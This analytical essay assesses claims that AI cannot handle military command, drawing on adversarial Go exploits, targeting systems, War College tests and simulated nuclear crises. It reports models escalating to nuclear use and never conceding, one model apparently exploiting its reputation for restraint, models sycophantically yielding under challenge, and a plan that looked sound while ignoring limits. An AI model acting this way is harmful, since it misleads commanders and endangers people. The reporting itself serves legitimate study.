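This is some of the best evidence for Hunter and Bowen's distrust of trained systems, and most of it appeared after their article. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but training it on examples of one ring did not teach it to handle a ring of a slightly different shape. An enemy in war may need to find only one such flaw.

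But Pelrine learned the trick by studying the games of a machine-learning program, which had found it by playing KataGo over and over. One trained system had produced a surprise that another couldn't handle, which is a problem for the view that machines can only repeat what has worked before. It also suggests that a rival's AI is a greater threat to an army's AI than a clever human general is.

### Magic: The Gathering and undecidability

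Hunter and Bowen's most ambitious argument about games concerns Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game with over 20,000 different cards. It relies on a theorem about undecidable problems, which are classes of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this. If such an algorithm, H, existed, we could write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong in at least this case.

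Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete*, showed how to build a computer out of a game of Magic. Turing's idealised machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what to write and which way to move. In the game, creatures form the tape. Each creature's type, such as Elf, Demon or Rhino, stands for one of 18 symbols, and its strength represents its distance from the head.

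One player, Alice, has to cast a card that weakens every creature by two, which kills only the creature under the head. Other cards, with altered wording, supply the rules. For example, when an Aetherborn dies, a white Sliver replaces it, which means "write symbol 18 and move left". If the machine halts, a blue creature appears and Alice wins; otherwise, the game is a draw.

Neither player has any choices left, and no luck or hidden cards are involved. An algorithm that could always tell who wins would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist. A player could set up the position with a legal 60-card tournament deck. A follow-up paper, *Magic: The Gathering Is as Hard as Arithmetic* (Biderman, 2020), proved that finding out whether a player has a winning strategy is much harder still.

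Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest obstacle to AI in command. They write that war is "logically 'undecidable'" and that computing power and datasets alone cannot resolve it. They also fault Payne for mentioning Turing's and Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics without explaining how AI would overcome those limits. They seem to reason that if even a card game with a written rulebook can be undecidable, war certainly is.

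The theorem does not support this. It rules out a method that is right about every possible position, and most positions in Magic are nothing like the one Churchill and colleagues built. People play Magic well, yet the theorem applies to them too. No human player can reliably tell who wins from a position like that one either, unless human minds can do something that no algorithm can, which Hunter and Bowen would have to argue separately.

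A program can play a game at a championship level before anyone has solved it. The draughts program Chinook held a world title from 1994, but its makers did not solve the game until 2007. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which is still unsolved. Similarly, a general only needs a plan that is better than the enemy's, even if it isn't perfect.

The word "undecidable" is also hard to apply to war, because a question can be proved undecidable only if it is stated exactly and has infinitely many cases. Nobody has described war that exactly. If somebody did, with a fixed number of units, a fixed list of moves and a deadline, the resulting question would be decidable in principle, though a computer might need longer than the age of the universe to answer it.

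Hunter and Bowen also make a better argument that doesn't rely on a theorem. Nobody can write down all the rules of war, and the two sides may not agree on what counts as winning. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises the optimal strategy, but a weaker objection to someone who promises only a useful advantage.

### Palantir, Anduril and the targeting systems

Hunter and Bowen criticized actual products in an interview that Angry Planet released on 28 May 2025. Angry Planet's notes describe the data-analysis company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril as pitching software agents that would help make command decisions in combat. The notes list topics without attribution, including "The enemy gets a vote", "Killing more doesn't mean winning more" and, last, "The very real military uses of AI". They also cover Israel's use of Microsoft products in Gaza to sort data, translate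 Arabic (sometimes wrongly) and help pick targets.

Palantir presents its software as an adviser. In its 2023 demonstration of AIP for Defense, an operator asks a chat window how to attack an enemy tank. The software offers three courses of action, and the operator sends them to a commander, who picks one. The company's Maven Smart System, which NATO bought in 2025, combines sensor data on one map and flags possible targets for people to approve.

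How much this approval means depends on how long people spend on it. Privacy International's *War Machines feat Stop Killer Robots and PAX*, from March 2026, covers Maven and Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely people are to be militants. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. The Israeli military replied that analysts must check every target independently. If the officers were right, Lavender came close to making the decisions in practice, although its formal role was to advise.

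The war on Iran in 2026 raised the same question on a larger scale. According to AI Now Institute's *Iran and AI on the Battlefield*, Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, was reportedly central to the American and Israeli campaign. The opening attack hit nearly 900 targets in 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds. One was a girls' school, where at least 165 people died. Staffs may have checked many of these targets in parallel and well in advance, and none of this is evidence that Claude chose the school. But given these figures, "Killing more doesn't mean winning more" is a fair challenge to anyone who measures such software by the number of targets it produces.

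Some military users now talk more like Hunter and Bowen than like the optimists. A foreword to *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026), written with AI assistance according to its note, rejects the idea that replacing judgment with faster computation will produce an advantage in decisions. *Fighting with Data* argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines, which makes it harder to distinguish deciding from advising.

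A planner at US Forces Japan describes in War on the Rocks how he and his colleagues used language models throughout campaign planning to draft, summarise and revise. The models saved a lot of time and improved the weakest work. They also let "unresolved choices hide behind orderly structure", so a plan could look finished before anyone had made the hard decisions.

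## How has the argument been received, and what do later tests show?

Some of the most enthusiastic users of Hunter and Bowen's argument teach at the US Army War College, which prepares senior officers for high command. They have adopted the argument's premise about abduction but not its conclusion about AI advisers.

### Who uses the argument

In May 2025, William Barry and Blair Wilcox wrote for the Modern War Institute that Hunter and Bowen "correctly note" that command needs judgment, which AI cannot supply. They recommend "human-hybrid" teams for strategy, in which people would work with a hybrid AI that joins a generative model to symbolic AI, software that follows rules people have written. They also want "deterministic" systems, which give the same answer to the same question every time. For example, a talented planner would take several hours to work out the time and fuel an infantry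 brigade needs to get from an airfield to its battle positions, and they expect hybrid AI to do the calculation in seconds.

On Hunter and Bowen's premises, a hybrid machine is no better at abduction than an ordinary one. Its symbolic half does deduction and its generative half does induction, and Larson holds that no combination of the two produces abduction. The human would have to supply the abduction, and the machine's advice would have to stay narrow. Hunter and Bowen could probably accept a machine that calculates fuel needs, since they accept automation where the rules are clear. But Barry and Wilcox call their teams "essential in directing military power to achieve political outcomes", which sounds like a much broader role.

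They do see a danger in this, which they call "minotaur drift" because a minotaur has an animal head directing a human body, the reverse of a centaur. Tired officers may start to follow a machine they should be supervising, and Barry and Wilcox think the risk is greatest in division and corps headquarters. This warning fits Hunter and Bowen's doubts about AI advisers better than the recommendation does.

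Shaheer Ahmad changes the argument less. In an April 2026 article in The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, he cites Hunter and Bowen for the claim that today's AI reasons inductively, and adds that war requires abduction. He applies this to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. By his account, both sides broke with their past patterns. India struck first at military targets instead of limiting its retaliation, and for the first time each side fired surface-to-surface missiles and attack drones at the other's military sites. A model fitted to their earlier crises might well have predicted a smaller conflict.

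Ahmad doesn't compare this with any actual forecast, by a machine or a person. Human analysts had the same earlier crises to learn from. His example therefore supports Hunter and Bowen's claim that war keeps producing new situations, but it doesn't show whether people handle them better than machines do.

Press coverage has been favorable but sparse. In August 2023, the Daily Beast quoted Hunter and Bowen at length but quoted no outside expert on their claims. It paired their article with a study by Niraj Kushwaha and Edward Lee of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, who traced how political violence in Africa between 1997 and 2019 spread from place to place like an avalanche. The pairing works well because a model like theirs can estimate where fighting will break out next without determining how a government should respond. The Daily Beast's example of induction, a program that assesses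 all the possible moves in chess, works less well because it is closer to deduction. Faculti published an interview page, *Artificial Intelligence, command decisions, and kitsch visions of war*, in 2024.

### Disagreement and other routes to the same conclusion

No journal seems to have published a direct rebuttal. That says little for or against the argument, since most academic articles never get one.

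Anthony Pfaff, also of the US Army War College, comes close to contradicting Hunter and Bowen in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the college's press, though he does not present it as a reply. He writes that AI-enabled systems are "particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning". In his opening example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles that are too widely spread for defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They have the model look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, while it also searches earlier reports for a precedent.

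In this example, people think of the explanations, and the machine notices the oddity and collects evidence. Hunter and Bowen have no good answer to this arrangement, because an officer can benefit from help with abduction even if the helper could not do all of it. But Pfaff made the example up, and in his summary he goes beyond it by also giving machines a share in "generating candidate explanations".

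Two works from 2025 reach conclusions similar to Hunter and Bowen's without relying on a theory of inference. *AI Won't Replace the General*, published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, draws on existing literature and on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people who lead the adoption of AI. It lists technological limits as one problem among several, alongside legal accountability and the role of private companies. Its researchers expect AI to change command posts and even military identity, but not steadily. In *AI, Automation, and War*, Anthony King, a sociologist of the armed forces, expects AI to help commanders make sense of data but not to take their place. He focuses mainly on the partnership between armed forces and technology companies that this requires.

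These arguments would still hold even if a machine were good at abduction, because someone would still have to answer in court for an unlawful attack, and nobody can put software on trial. But they depend on laws and habits that parliaments and armies can change, whereas Hunter and Bowen claim to have found a permanent barrier.

### A staff assistant that could not calculate

In late May 2025, the Army War College tried out Donovan, a language model system from Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game. In the college's games that July, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released in May 2024. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe weaknesses that made it a poor planner. When players asked how long a movement would take, it generated a guess from its data instead of calculating the answer. It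 could not reason reliably about geography, and it did not retain earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

None of these failures involves abduction, because working out when a column will arrive from its route and speed is deduction. Hunter and Bowen assume that machines can calculate, but Donovan couldn't do even that reliably.

Newer systems have largely overcome the first of these weaknesses. Current AI agents routinely write and run short programs, so they do not need to guess at arithmetic, and mapping software can supply distances. But Donovan did not improve, Wilcox and Pfaff explain, because the programme that paid for its licences could not pay for further development. Armies may therefore be using weaker AI than the public has, which is a practical reason for caution that does not depend on any argument about logic.

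In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report two more episodes with Donovan. On 18 July 2025, a team playing a game about the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, and one of them still deferred to it, saying "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. This supports Hunter and Bowen's warning about advisers quite well, because a bad recommendation did harm even though people kept the final say.

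The other episode took place on 1 July, when student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals left out Taiwan. Donovan never prompted them to consider it, but the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call this a failure of abductive logic, arguing that the model had nothing to point it to Taiwan because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it.

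That explanation is hard to accept. Writing about China and the United States often discusses Taiwan, so a model trained on it had plenty of precedent. Donovan failed to connect familiar material to the case at hand, but so did the students, who presumably were capable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. They also quote Wellington's remark about guessing what is on the other side of the hill as defining command as "the art of deduction", although that kind of guess is a standard example of abduction.

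The claim has nonetheless gained authority as one War College article after another has repeated it. Barry and Wilcox quoted Hunter and Bowen and asserted that generative AI cannot reason abductively. Wilcox and Metcalf cited Barry and Wilcox for this claim and added the Taiwan episode. A few months later, three of their colleagues wrote that Wilcox and Metcalf had demonstrated it, though one student exercise is very little support for such a general claim.

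### The oral examination

Those three colleagues were reporting a test that the machines passed. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, gave four AI systems the oral examination that the college's students take after their core courses. In February and March 2026, three panels with eight examiners in all spoke to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in voice mode. Each panel asked two or three questions from the students' list of 12. One question called for an American strategy to keep hostile powers from establishing a presence in the Western Hemisphere. The examiners then pressed for theories, examples and missing steps, as they would with a student. The systems had no course materials.

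No examiner failed any of the systems. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28. Six of the eight examiners rated the systems' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students.

The examiners knew they were talking to machines, and some sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. They also disagreed a good deal. One comment put the AI among the best students of the past five years, and another described it as "barely passing". One examiner gave grades in the A range but later predicted much lower ones in a survey. The ranking of the four systems is therefore less certain than scores with decimals make it seem, but it is unlikely that all four passed by luck.

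The examination bears mainly on Hunter and Bowen's claim that machines lack judgment. The college's marking guide counts "reflective judgment" as part of strategic thinking, so by the college's standard the systems showed at least some judgment. Boyce and colleagues reply that the examination measures a student's grasp of strategic ideas and leaves out independent decisions with serious consequences. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could add that a colonel who takes the examination has perhaps twenty years of service, which the examiners don't need to test. The examiners can infer much less from a pass by a machine, which has no service record.

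This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the examination cannot show that AI fails at abduction. Boyce and colleagues claim that their findings support that conclusion, even though every system passed and they say in the same article that the unscripted questions test something "closer to abductive reasoning" than ordinary benchmarks do.

The examiners' better evidence for Hunter and Bowen is how the systems responded to pressure. When an examiner challenged Claude over a planning error, it answered at once, "Of course. You're right." Claude may have been right to concede, but the examiners found that all four systems tended to give way instead of defending a position. In the cyberattack test in *AbductionBench*, by contrast, models usually stuck with the first culprit they had named as new evidence came in. The tests used different systems and tasks, so the comparison is loose. If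 both patterns hold more widely, language models would make poor staff officers, because they are too slow to drop an idea when the evidence contradicts it and too quick to drop one when a superior objects.

All four systems also got worse as the sessions went on, and Gemini deteriorated so badly that its voice became unrecognisable. The decline may be partly due to voice mode. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the grades are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do in such an examination. The newer models may not be better at defending their positions when challenged, since knowing more about strategy would not by itself make them so.

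### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, whose book Hunter and Bowen criticise most often, has since tested how language models behave as strategists. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

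On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose before seeing the other's move. The 30 possible actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, up to 1,000, which the models could not see. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side that had chosen it, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack. Twelve of the 21 games had an announced deadline.

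| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games between copies of the same model. Every win was by one model over another, so the counts don't measure how a human leader would have done. The models' actions are more informative. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model ever chose one, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Payne also cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts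 in a simulated US-China crisis.

Hunter and Bowen worry about induction because an enemy can stop behaving as he did before. One of the deadline games illustrates this. GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and on the 18th it threatened escalation but did very little. Gemini noted this "consistent pattern" of threats without action and predicted a large conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Its reasoning included the right explanation, but its prediction followed the past record.

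However, the surprise came from GPT-5.2, which is also a machine-learning system. Payne thinks that it exploited its reputation for restraint. It may have planned less than that, since it became more aggressive under deadlines in general, but either way it did not simply repeat its past behaviour. The models could also predict each other's behaviour fairly well when no deadline applied, with Claude off by an average of 85 points on the hidden scale and Gemini by 149.

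A defender can fairly object that a simulation is not war. Payne's models picked from a fixed list, the program decided who had won, and nobody died. The objection is somewhat weaker here than it was for chess, because the players could hide their intentions and could not always control their own forces. But the lack of human players is a serious gap. If presidents and generals had misread GPT-5.2 in the same way, the problem would lie with strategy rather than with machines.

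These results also come from older models. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost nine months old when Payne's paper came out, and all three companies have released stronger models since. Some of the behaviour may persist in newer models. In an earlier tournament built on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models cooperative even to their own disadvantage. Payne saw similar tendencies in the next generation of models. That is a reason to repeat the nuclear games with each new model before assuming that the old results do or don't still hold.

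### Forecasting

Recent progress in forecasting is harder for Hunter and Bowen to explain. The forecasting platform Metaculus tests professional forecasters against bots, which are programs built on AI models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, which is a statistical tie because two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

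The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The benchmark compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

Despite the tie between teams, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind, according to Wilson. A headquarters that bought an average bot would get much worse forecasts than one that chose well.

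Even so, the trend counts against the claim that more data and computing power cannot solve the problem. In mid-2025, a defender of that claim could have cited this contest as evidence of a human advantage that machine learning could not remove. About a year later, that advantage was gone or too small to detect. Better software around the models may explain part of the change, but the bots still ran on machine learning.

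Hunter and Bowen could answer that a forecast is not a decision. Somebody else writes the forecaster's question, sets a date and decides what will count as an answer, and usually nobody is trying to fool the forecaster. One question in the spring contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The signals officer had a harder problem because she had to consider, without being prompted, whether the enemy had switched to field telephones.

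Once she has thought of it, though, her commander will want to know how likely the division is to attack by the next night. Much of what a general wants from an intelligence staff is forecasts like this. Hunter and Bowen think that advising also takes abduction, so they have to explain how the best bots can match professionals at forecasting. Goldfarb and Lindsay do not have this problem, because they expected machines to get good at prediction. The contest leaves a gap that matters to both pairs of authors, because few public questions concern an enemy who knows what the forecaster expects and is trying to prove the forecast wrong.
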